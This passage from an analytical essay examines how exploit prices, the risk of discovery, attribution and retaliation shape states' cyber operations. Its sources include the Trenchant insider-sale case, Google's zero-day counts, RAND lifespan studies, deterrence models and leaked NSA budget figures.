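The largest contract, signed in December 2023, was for $2 million, which prosecutors noted matched an offer the broker had advertised that September. The advertised prices therefore had some basis, though this one was only a tenth of the maximum. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, puts the total value of the contracts at up to $4 million and the amount Williams received at $1.3 million, for eight exploit components. Per component, that averages up to $500,000 promised and $162,500 received. Neither average is directly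 comparable to a $20 million offer for a complete chain, because a chain needs several components.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, so Williams copied it to a portable drive. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its software. It gave oversight of the internal investigation to Williams, who became general manager that month. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reported that Williams had also noticed a South Korean broker using code from an earlier sale. Williams still sold Operation Zero at least one more tool after that. The last contract, for $500,000, dates from June 2025, when the FBI was already investigating.

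On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Williams had estimated that the theft of just two of the tools cost Trenchant about $35 million. The court later ordered $10 million in restitution on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day. Even the $10 million is more than the contracts promised for all eight components. One likely reason is that Trenchant could have sold each tool to several governments for as long as it worked, whereas Williams had to sell in secret to a buyer that may not have known where the tools came from. Operation Zero therefore benefited from expensive research without paying its full cost.

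It is not publicly known whether the Russian government received the tools. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says the broker advertises itself as a supplier to that government, among other customers. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026), but has not named the user. Williams's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to any foreign government.

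On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. One of the five is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, in the first use of a US law on the theft of trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

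Sanctions can do little to stop Operation Zero, a Russian broker, from selling to Russian customers, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency. Sanctions may have more effect on its suppliers, because researchers in the United States and allied countries now take a greater legal risk by dealing with it. If fewer of these researchers are willing to sell, Russian buyers may have to pay more or accept worse exploits.

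### What rising prices show

The highest advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose 14-fold, from $500,000 in 2015 to $7 million at Crowdfense in 2024. Inflation explains little of the increase, since American consumer prices rose by only about a third. The two prices come from different brokers, whose requirements may have differed. But Crowdfense's own top offer for an iPhone exploit chain rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, while consumer prices rose by less than a quarter.

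Better-protected phones are probably part of the explanation. Charrier and colleagues describe several chains from 2025 that combined three or more flaws because attackers had to get past more barriers. They also examined exploits that escape a browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep malicious web pages away from the rest of the device. Every such exploit from 2025 relied on a particular operating system or piece of hardware, such as one manufacturer's graphics chip, so it worked on fewer devices than an exploit for a general browser flaw would. In the formula above, hardening can both raise K and reduce n.

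Advertising must explain some of the movement in these prices. Zerodium offered a temporary $1 million bounty for iPhone exploits in 2015. By August 2016 the offer was $500,000, Fortune (2016) reported, and in September it rose to $1.5 million. iPhones can't have become three times as hard to attack within a few weeks. A broker pays only when someone delivers a working exploit, and a very large offer attracts press coverage and researchers.

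A shortage of willing sellers can also raise prices. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered $20 million, nearly three times what Crowdfense advertised for the same phones the following year. Many Western researchers won't sell to a Russian broker or fear prosecution if they do, so the higher price may reflect Operation Zero's difficulty finding sellers rather than the security of the phones.

Finally, more governments may want exploits, or the same governments may want more. Operation Zero attributed its 2023 increase to high demand. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* attributed Zerodium's 2019 increases to growing demand and harder targets. Operation Zero has since offered up to $4 million for a chain against Telegram, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. The messaging app is very popular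 in Russia and Ukraine, so the offer may reflect whose messages the firm's customers want to read more than the strength of Telegram's defences.

Prices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, so it would help to know how many zero-days attackers use each year. Governments would buy fewer exploits if development costs rose and demand stayed the same, but more if demand grew and development costs stayed the same.

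### What Google counted in 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. The total has stayed between about 60 and 100 for five years. Higher prices with no clear fall in use would make sense if exploits had become harder to develop and governments were willing to pay more. But the evidence for this is weak, because nobody knows how many zero-days go unnoticed.

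Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), commercial surveillance vendors definitely or probably used 18 of these, and state-sponsored espionage groups used 15. Charrier and colleagues attribute the other nine to confirmed or likely criminals seeking money. 2025 was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

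States may have been responsible for more than the 15 that Google attributed to espionage groups. A Google engineer told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to nation-states. If the vendors' customers were all governments, states were behind 33 of the 42, or nearly four in five. Google attributed at least ten of those 15 to groups linked to China and none to North Korean groups, compared with five the year before.

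The nine criminal cases show that states aren't the only attackers who use zero-days. In one campaign, extortionists used at least one zero-day in Oracle's business software, stole data from companies that ran it, and sent ransom demands to executives at hundreds of organisations.

Google's count misses or obscures a good deal:

- It includes only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed, and all of them now have patches. An exploit that has never been caught is not in the data.
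- It probably understates attacks on routers, firewalls and other edge devices, which connect a network to the internet. Most can't run the software that defenders use to detect intruders. Google found 14 zero-days in such devices.
- It counts flaws, not attacks. A chain of three flaws adds three to the total, whether the attacker uses it on one person or a thousand. Better protection can therefore raise the count, and Google thinks longer chains help explain why mobile zero-days rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025.
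- More than half of the cases have no attribution, and the most careful attackers may be among them.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Schneier on Security's *The Proliferation of Zero-days* quotes an article about an earlier count that had more than doubled. None of the experts interviewed for the article believed that attacks had increased that much. They thought defenders had become better at catching them. A low count may likewise reflect attacks that were missed. Browsers made up less than 10% of Google's cases in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that better protection is working, but they add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

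Some attackers may have moved to easier targets, as a limited budget would lead them to do. Business software and equipment accounted for a record 48% of the zero-days in 2025. Others avoid the cost of a full chain by settling for less access. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw in a Samsung component that automatically processes images. That flaw alone could give attackers all the photos and videos in the phone's media library, which may be all that a surveillance customer wants. They haven't confirmed that anyone used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but attackers did use two similar flaws as zero-days.

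### A computation that only a state could afford

Some attacks cost far more than any advertised exploit. The clearest example is breaking 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can monitor. Both computers calculate with the same large prime number. The prime need not be secret, and millions of servers used the same few primes for convenience.

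*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) explained why this was dangerous. Most of the work needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the results against every server with that prime. For a 1024-bit prime, the paper estimated that this first stage would take about 45 million core-years (a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year). Breaking each connection would then take about 30 core-days. The one-time computation is therefore more than 500 million times as large as the computation for each connection.

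They estimated that a machine with specially designed chips, costing a few hundred million dollars, could break about one such prime a year. Breaking the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18% of the million most popular HTTPS websites. Breaking a second would have exposed traffic to 66% of VPN servers, which organisations use to protect remote access to their networks, and 26% of servers using SSH, a tool for controlling computers remotely.

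A thief probably could not have recovered such an outlay, but an intelligence agency that wanted to read large amounts of foreign traffic could reasonably have considered it a bargain. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done it, but this isn't proof, since the NSA could have got into VPN traffic in other ways.

The cost of such computations has since fallen sharply. RSA, another common encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. The best known methods for attacking RSA and Diffie-Hellman are closely related. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by PostQuantum.com, reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits in September 2026 with the company's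 coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude sixteen days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips used for AI.

A 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the best factoring method. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of these processors in data centres. But factoring one RSA key normally exposes only its owner, while breaking a shared Diffie-Hellman prime exposes everyone who uses it.

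Both records used machines that would otherwise have been idle. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues imagined a state building a special-purpose machine. By 2026, AI companies already owned suitable hardware, bought for other reasons, so using it added much less cost. Most websites have moved to longer keys since 2015, which protects their new traffic. Anyone who recorded the older traffic can still decrypt it once the computation becomes cheap enough.

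## What a state loses when an operation is discovered

An agency usually leaves traces on a victim's computer when it breaks in, but leaves none when it decrypts traffic it has already recorded. If someone finds the traces, the agency may lose tools, access, secrecy and political standing. These losses are in addition to the price of an exploit, which the agency pays whether or not anyone notices the operation.

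This loss varies widely. An attacker may easily replace an account that an AI company has banned, while an agency that loses access to a foreign ministry's systems may need years to regain it.

### The cost of each use

Suppose an exploit costs K, and each use carries a chance h of ending its life, for instance because the victim notices the attack and the software's maker then patches the flaw. The exploit lasts 1 ÷ h uses on average, so each use costs:

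K × h

If an exploit costs $5 million and each use has a 1% chance of exposing it, it lasts 100 uses on average, and each use costs $50,000. If the chance is 10%, it lasts only ten uses on average, and each costs $500,000. Two agencies that pay the same price for an exploit can therefore have very different costs per use.

The formula also implies that an agency can spread a fixed cost over only about 1 ÷ h attacks, because the exploit will usually be unusable after that. Schechter and Smith's rule gives the same result for thieves, who should buy an exploit only if the average profit per use is more than K × h.

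A discovered operation may also bring retaliation. If a is the probability that the victim's government attributes the attack correctly and R is the damage its retaliation does, the expected cost of each use becomes:

h × (K + a × R)

With h at 10%, a at 50% and R at $20 million, the $5 million exploit costs $1.5 million per use. The table shows what happens when one of these figures doubles and the others stay the same.

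| Change | Cost per use |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5m |
| Price of the exploit doubles to $10m | $2m |
| Attribution becomes certain | $2.5m |
| Damage from retaliation doubles to $40m | $2.5m |
| Chance of discovery doubles to 20% | $3m |

Better detection has the largest effect because h multiplies both kinds of loss. This advantage depends on the attacker having more to lose than the exploit. If nobody retaliates, doubling the price and doubling the chance of discovery have the same effect, and either one raises the cost from $500,000 to $1 million. But discovery usually costs an agency some access as well. If it has to spend another $6 million getting back into other networks where it used the same tool, each use costs $600,000 more. (The formula doesn't say which improvement is cheaper for the defender to make.)

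The NSA seems to follow a similar logic. Smeets's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations describes FOXACID, an NSA tool that matches exploits to targets. The agency saves its most valuable exploits for its most important targets and uses low-value ones against technically sophisticated targets that are likely to detect an attack. If each use carries a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss per use is $5,000 for a $50,000 exploit and $500,000 for a $5 million one.

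The formula can overstate the loss. A patched exploit still works on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch, so the agency may keep using it. If 30% of the exploit's value survives discovery, the cost per use in the main example falls from $1.5 million to $1.35 million. When defenders find one flaw in an exploit chain, the agency may need to replace only that part.

The formula can also understate the loss, because an exploit can stop working even if it is never used. Someone else may find the flaw, or the maker may remove it by accident while rewriting the program. R is the least certain of the four quantities because it depends on what a foreign government decides to do, and that government may have reasons to do nothing.

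### Using an exploit now or keeping it for later

An agency that can't buy a replacement loses whatever else it could have done with the exploit. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out how an attacker should weigh this loss against the benefit of acting now. Their model has three main ingredients:

- The stakes are what the attacker stands to gain from using the exploit in the present situation. The attacker knows the current stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur.
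- Stealth is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.

Their simplest example sets each year's stakes by rolling a die. The attacker chooses a threshold T and uses the exploit whenever the stakes, s, are at least T. Let G be the average gain when this happens, S the stealth, P the persistence, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The value of the exploit, V, is then:

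V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + w × S × V) + Pr(s < T) × w × P × V

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the exploit, and the second covers years of waiting. Suppose S is 0.4, P is 0.8 and w is 0.9. The exploit is worth 5.47 if the attacker strikes every year, but 2.94 if the attacker waits for a six, because it will probably stop working before a six comes up. The best policy is to strike on a three or higher, which makes the exploit worth 5.77.

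The threshold is three because using the exploit lowers its chance of surviving the year from 0.8 to 0.4. The attacker gives up 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, in future gains, which is worth doing for stakes of three but not two. This is the same calculation as K × h, with the exploit's future value in place of its price. What the agency paid for the exploit matters only if it can buy another at that price.

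An attacker has more reason to wait for high stakes when its exploit is more persistent or less stealthy. With persistence at 0.8, an exploit with stealth of 0.7 is worth using whatever the stakes. If better detection cuts its stealth to 0.1, the attacker should wait until the stakes reach three, and the exploit loses more than half its value. The target is then safer in ordinary years, but the attacker still strikes when the stakes are high.

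Waiting is even more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold in their main example rises from the third-lowest stakes to the fourth-lowest. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and has no reason to wait. A government that has seen few serious attacks in peacetime can't assume that its rivals lack the means to launch them, because those rivals may be waiting for higher stakes.

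One of their cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. All three conditions favoured using it early. It relied on four zero-days, and a patch for any of them might have stopped it working, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it very stealthy. It damaged centrifuges by briefly changing their speed, hid the changes from the control panel, and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying the programme would matter much less once Iran could build a bomb.

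The worm disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed the programme by about six months. But it escaped and infected computers around the world, which led to its discovery. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers may not have given this risk enough weight. The operation broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, a loss that no budget for exploits would include. It also alerted the owners of power stations and other infrastructure to the danger, which Axelrod and Iliev count as a benefit because some of those owners were American.

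Stuxnet fits the model, but this is weak evidence for it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated its stealth and persistence after the event. They had similar freedom to choose estimates for China's routine espionage, which defenders often discovered. The Chinese army seemed to use its exploits when little was at stake, and they suggest that it may have expected the exploits to expire soon or to stay hidden from some targets. The model can explain almost any decision if its users have enough freedom to choose these values. Axelrod and Iliev also used the model to predict that the growing trade in zero-days would lower the price of each one, but advertised prices have risen steeply since 2014.

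### How long zero-days last

Persistence is easier to estimate with data on exploits known only to their owner's circle. RAND, an American research organisation, obtained such data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). The data covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from a single group of exploit developers that the study calls BUSBY. More than half of the flaws these exploits used were still publicly unknown.

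Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its developers discover the flaw, though a quarter last no more than about 18 months and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw and the kind of software made no statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, but the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year and about 40% over the whole 14 years, so any rediscovery figure needs to be given with its period. If nothing else ended an exploit's life, an annual rate of 5.7% would imply an average life of more than 17 years. This differs from the 6.9-year estimate partly because the two calculations use different samples and methods. The 5.7% is a median across separate years, while the average life comes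 from a statistical model of 127 exploits, many of which were still alive.

These lifetimes are long enough for an agency to hold an exploit until the stakes are high. If an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and is equally likely to be lost at any time, it has about an 87% chance of surviving a year. But if an operation depends on four such exploits, as Stuxnet did, the chance that all four survive a year is only about 56%, assuming that each is lost independently of the others.

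Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which Ablon and Bogart see as a possible argument for developing exploits in-house. The short lifespan also fits Smeets's point that a buyer who can't be sure who else owns an exploit has a reason to use it quickly. Replacing an exploit may take little labour, since the median time from finding a suitable flaw to finishing a working exploit was 22 days, not counting the search for the flaw.

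The study has several limits:

- All the data came from one source. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might own, but outsiders can't check this.
- An exploit counts as dead only when somebody makes the flaw public. If a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, the exploit still counts as alive.
- The study measures survival over time, and doesn't say how often BUSBY's customers used each exploit. It therefore can't supply h, the chance that a single use ends an exploit's life.
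- The data end in 2016. If AI models find flaws in bulk, as Carlini and colleagues expected, exploits may now die sooner.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, gives much shorter lifetimes. It covers 233 flaws, most of them zero-days that attackers had used. It estimates how long each could have been exploited by counting the days from the last major software update before the flaw's discovery to the patch. The average was 132 days for phones and 1,115 days for business infrastructure such as routers and email servers. The data include only flaws that somebody found and patched, so they leave out the longest-lived ones, whereas BUSBY's stockpile included many flaws that nobody else had found. The lifetime of an exploit in regular use may fall between the two studies' estimates.

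Tierney and colleagues then simulated the cost of keeping at least five cyber weapons working. They roughly estimated $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each of the five. When they assumed a weapon lasts only until the next minor software update, the programme had to develop more weapons to meet the same target. Frequent updates can therefore raise an agency's costs even if the price of each weapon stays the same and nobody detects an attack.

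### Why one aggressive state shelters others

A government can add to an attacker's losses by retaliating. Solomon's *Cyberdeterrence between Nation-States* argues that a threat of retaliation works only if the attacker knows which acts will trigger it, believes the defender will carry it out, and expects it to hurt more than the attack is worth. The attacker must also expect the defender to find out who was responsible. A defender can demonstrate that ability by publishing its evidence, but attackers can learn from it how to avoid leaving any next time.

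In the early 2000s, hackers broke into US military networks and stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software in a campaign known as Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of establishing who was responsible.

Doubt about who attacked reduces a, the probability of correct attribution. It can also keep the defender from retaliating, as *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows. In the paper's model, one defender faces several potential attackers and sees only imperfect evidence of who attacked. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty state but loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when sufficiently sure.

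Suppose the defender suspects only countries A and B, and retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure who attacked. After an attack, it finds evidence that is twice as likely to appear if B was responsible as if A was. If the two countries attack equally often, the defender is 67% sure that B did it, and retaliates. Now suppose A starts attacking three times as often as B. With the same evidence, the defender is only 40% sure that B did it, so B escapes punishment. B can therefore attack more with less risk of retaliation, even though its own operations haven't changed.

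As B attacks more, it becomes more suspect again, which keeps the attacks from escalating endlessly. If B also tripled its attacks, the defender would again be 67% sure. The defender's suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others, which is why the model has only one equilibrium.

Some attackers frame a country that is more likely to be suspected. According to American authorities, Russia's GRU attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Investigators can also blame the wrong country when nobody has tried to frame it. In 1998, US investigators initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, through which the attacks had passed. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

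Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender is 70% sure of the attacker's identity after a certain kind of evidence and always retaliates. It then adopts a new forensic test that leaves it 95% sure in half of these cases and 45% sure in the other half. If it now retaliates only when it is 95% sure, a guilty attacker's chance of punishment falls from 100% to about 68%. Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the additional attacks are especially hard to attribute. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks when this doesn't change how easy the attacker is to identify.

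The model also implies that a defender that can commit itself in advance should direct extra retaliation at the states that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to threats. These need not be the most aggressive states. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three researchers warn that focusing only on China and Russia would tempt other countries to attack more.

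Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who is certain of the culprit will want to retaliate. They do this on purpose, to isolate the effect of doubt, but in practice a government may know who was responsible and still decide not to act. One example is Salt Typhoon, a long espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China broke into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as a network of a US state's Army National Guard. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025).

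Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that officials feared sanctions would damage a trade deal framework agreed in October, and that the administration had made no public response to the campaign by 9 December. If an attacker expects no response, R falls to zero however good the attribution is. In the example with a $5 million exploit and a 10% chance of discovery, the cost per use would drop from $1.5 million to $500,000.

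### Indictments, sanctions and the 2015 agreement

Since 2014, American prosecutors have charged foreign state hackers whom they are unlikely to put on trial, because the accused live in countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States. In *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation on cases from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, Nguyen (2022) argues that such charges can still deter by labeling the accused as criminals and embarrassing the country behind the attack. This hurts attackers who want status but not those who want money. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals to raise revenue for the state, continued operating after an indictment.

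Charges can also put the individual at risk of arrest while travelling. Nguyen describes a wealthy Russian hacker, not a state employee, who was arrested on a family holiday in the Maldives, even though the country had no extradition treaty with the United States. An intelligence officer who never travels abroad faces little risk, but a contractor who hopes to work or study in the West may have a good deal to lose. The penalty then falls on the person doing the work, while the agency that ordered it may only have to find a replacement.

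China is the strongest case for political pressure. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged members of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with hacking. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. Chinese commercial espionage against the United States fell sharply around this time. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, call it one of the steepest drops in any adversary's activity. They credit sustained American pressure that had begun by 2013, and cite two former US officials and the security company FireEye to confirm the decline.

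It is hard to tell which measure was responsible. Nguyen thinks the timing points to the indictment and that the 2015 agreement had limited influence on later behaviour, but acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that indictments deter. If the decline began in 2014, the agreement can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. The figures also include only detected intrusions, so they would have fallen whether hackers stopped or just became more careful. China would have lost something even if its hackers only became more careful, because careful operations take more work.

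Chinese hacking didn't end. Prosecutors say i-Soon worked for Chinese security agencies from about 2016 to 2023, and Google reported that Chinese operators stole intellectual property from technology companies in a campaign it investigated in 2025. The agreement didn't prohibit ordinary espionage, so not all of this hacking broke it, and Salt Typhoon's intrusions into phone companies may have been compatible with it. The agreement may therefore have temporarily changed what China's hackers stole without reducing the Chinese government's demand for foreign secrets.

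Nguyen's later cases are less encouraging. Chinese hackers shifted towards making money, which Nguyen takes as a sign that earlier indictments had discouraged attacks carried out for prestige. An indictment of members of APT40, a Chinese espionage group, failed to deter despite support from an international coalition.

The theory also depends on identifying motives correctly. Nguyen reports that Iranian attacks with SamSam ransomware stopped immediately after an indictment, and classifies the attackers as thrill-seekers. Classifying them as profit-seekers would make the same case evidence against the theory.

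Sanctions raise a different problem, because a government can impose a given penalty only once. Nguyen argues that imposing economic sanctions too early can undermine an indictment by leaving the accused with nothing more to fear. In the cost formula, R includes only the extra damage that a new attack would bring. If an agency's officers will remain under sanctions whatever they do, those sanctions add nothing to R. A credible promise to lift them if attacks stop would restore some of the pressure. Sanctions on suppliers, such as those on Operation Zero, work differently because they don't depend on persuading an agency to stop.

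### Contesting operations continuously

Some strategists conclude from this record that threats are the wrong tool. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states in cyberspace are in constant contact and always looking for an advantage over one another, so a country that waits for an attack before considering a response will keep losing ground. In their view, its cyber forces have to act continuously against rivals' operations. US Cyber Command adopted this approach, known as persistent engagement, in 2018.

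One attraction of disruption is that it doesn't depend on the attacker's fear. If Cyber Command disables the servers an agency uses or exposes its malware, the agency has to replace them whether or not it believes threats of future action. In the cost formula, these operations raise h and the cost of replacing what the agency loses. They also aren't tied to the trade negotiations that can stop sanctions, although a president may still veto an operation for diplomatic reasons.

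The strategists also claim that rivals will gradually learn from repeated clashes which actions are acceptable, and that this will make cyberspace more stable. Healey and Snyder accept that persistent engagement may check some operations but doubt that it will bring stability. Rivals learn these limits more easily when their aims are narrow and compatible, but Healey and Snyder think Russia wants to destabilise the West, China wants foreign technology and the ability to threaten American infrastructure, and the United States increasingly wants dominance. Each state is therefore likely to regard its own operations as acceptable and its rivals' as treacherous, and to respond to theirs by escalating.

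Healey and Snyder see no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years, and they say the consequences of attacks keep getting worse. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary backed down. Healey and Snyder object that the theory's only response to continued attacks is to counterattack harder, so no amount of failure would count against it. In 2018, Healey had asked for deadlines and criteria for judging success or failure.

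This criticism counts more against the promise of stability than against disruption itself. Attacks might have grown even faster without Cyber Command's operations, and its successful operations may be secret. Healey and Snyder's preferred example is uncertain for the same reason, since nobody knows how much commercial espionage China would have carried out after 2014 without American pressure. That espionage did visibly decline, but China could give up this one kind of theft without giving up espionage altogether. Healey and Snyder themselves would put more effort into fortifying networks than into striking back.

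## Whether states behave as if cost did not matter

Healey and Snyder's preference for fortifying networks makes most sense if states respond to higher costs. According to the opening argument, they don't, because they need no revenue from an attack and their budgets far exceed the cost of an attempt. Budgets, attack methods and supplier contracts provide some evidence on both claims.

### A leaked American budget

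The most detailed evidence comes from a secret US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to The Washington Post in 2013. It records 231 offensive cyber operations by American intelligence services in 2011, according to The Japan Times (2013). Nearly 75% of them were against top-priority targets, SecurityWeek reported.

Through its GENIE programme, the NSA puts hidden software, called implants, into foreign computers, routers and firewalls. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's chapter *Computer Network Operations*, officials requested $651.7 million for GENIE for the 2013 fiscal year, with 1,231 civilian and 639 military positions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* cites an estimate of about $10 billion for the whole NSA, which would make GENIE roughly 6.5% of the agency's budget.

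The chapter lists its best-known figure, $25.1 million for secretly buying software flaws, as an increase over the previous year. The money was for "additional" purchases and for helping tools stay on the systems they infect. Total spending on flaws was therefore probably higher, although *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the $25.1 million as the NSA's annual budget for such purchases. The NSA also developed in-house most of the flaws it used, according to Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* (2013).

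The increase alone would have bought about 500 exploits at the $50,000 that Miller received in 2006, or 100 at the $250,000 that an American government contractor paid for an iPhone exploit in 2012. The increase was less than 4% of GENIE's budget, so the price of a single exploit was clearly not going to stop the NSA.

The budget looks less overwhelming compared with the number of targets. The table shows GENIE's budget request divided by what its managers expected to have in place in 2013.

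| Expected in 2013 | Number | GENIE budget for each |
|---|---|---|
| Points of presence in foreign systems | 85,000–96,000 | $6,800–$7,700 |
| Active accesses | 9,000–10,000 | $65,000–$72,000 |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports | 750–800 | $815,000–$869,000 |

These averages overstate the cost of one more break-in, because much of the money went to tools and infrastructure that every operation shared. They also leave out spending from earlier years and from the military intelligence budget. Even so, they suggest that useful access was much scarcer than access in general. The managers expected fewer than one in ten active accesses to contribute to a report.

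The NSA also paid attention to cost. It usually broke in remotely with tools it already had, to "maximize agility and minimize risk and cost", and sent people to plant hardware only when that failed. Managers planned to automate work that operators had been doing by hand and, partly to save money, to hide more of their hardware in commercial products. Although the total budget rose by 2%, they gave up $13.3 million to help reduce the federal deficit and cut $13.2 million from the development of implants against wireless monitoring systems.

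Officials asking Congress for money have a reason to sound thrifty, but the cuts are stronger evidence that cost matters to them. The same managers wanted 55–60% of their reporting to come from hard targets, about five percentage points more than the year before. The budget model predicts that a rich agency will cut some work while pursuing hard targets.

### More money and too few operators

Nobody has published an equally detailed budget since. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a single total of $81.9 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds $50.0 billion, also without a breakdown.

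The Pentagon says more about its own cyber spending. It requested $15.1 billion for 2026, including $5.4 billion for cyberspace operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). For 2027, MeriTalk reports a request of nearly $20.5 billion, including $7.7 billion for operations. The request for operations rose 43%, but it covers defending American networks as well, so it doesn't show how much spending on intrusions has grown since GENIE.

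Even that much money leaves requests unmet. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". Sutton was arguing for a larger arsenal, and commanders who don't pay for operations themselves would probably request too many under any budget, but someone still has to decide which requests to refuse.

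Part of the shortage is of skilled people. Sutton (2026) told Congress in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* that the department had significant trouble recruiting people with the right aptitude and keeping its most experienced operators, who can earn more in private companies. Its reform plan prioritizes deeper skills over a larger force. Money helps with both problems, but an agency can't quickly turn a larger budget into experienced operators.

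The Pentagon hopes AI will help. US Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The percentage implies that it had about $5 million the year before. Sutton expects AI to take over lower-risk work and free operators for specialised tasks. If it does, safeguards that work by using up an attacker's skilled labour will constrain rich states less than they do now.

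### Why state hackers often manage without a zero-day

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, the head of the NSA's elite hacking unit, spoke at a security conference about how to frustrate attackers like his own staff (the official record is Joyce 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). Many people think states run their operations on zero-days, he said, "but it's not that common", according to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). He said that persistence and focus were enough to get into a large company, and that other ways in were easier, less risky and more productive than zero-days.

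Joyce described operators who get to know a network better than its designers do and wait for an opening. The opening could be an unpatched flaw, a password left in a script, an employee's own laptop or a connected heating system. NSA teams that tested a network and reported its weaknesses sometimes found the same ones when they returned two years later.

This patience fits an attacker who never gives up. But Good Morning America reported Joyce as also saying that "well-run networks really do make our job hard". Joyce recommended patching promptly, limiting permissions and having someone read the logs. Joyce added that the NSA held very few zero-days, but an NSA official has reason to play down the stockpile, and the 2013 budget included money for more than a handful of purchases.

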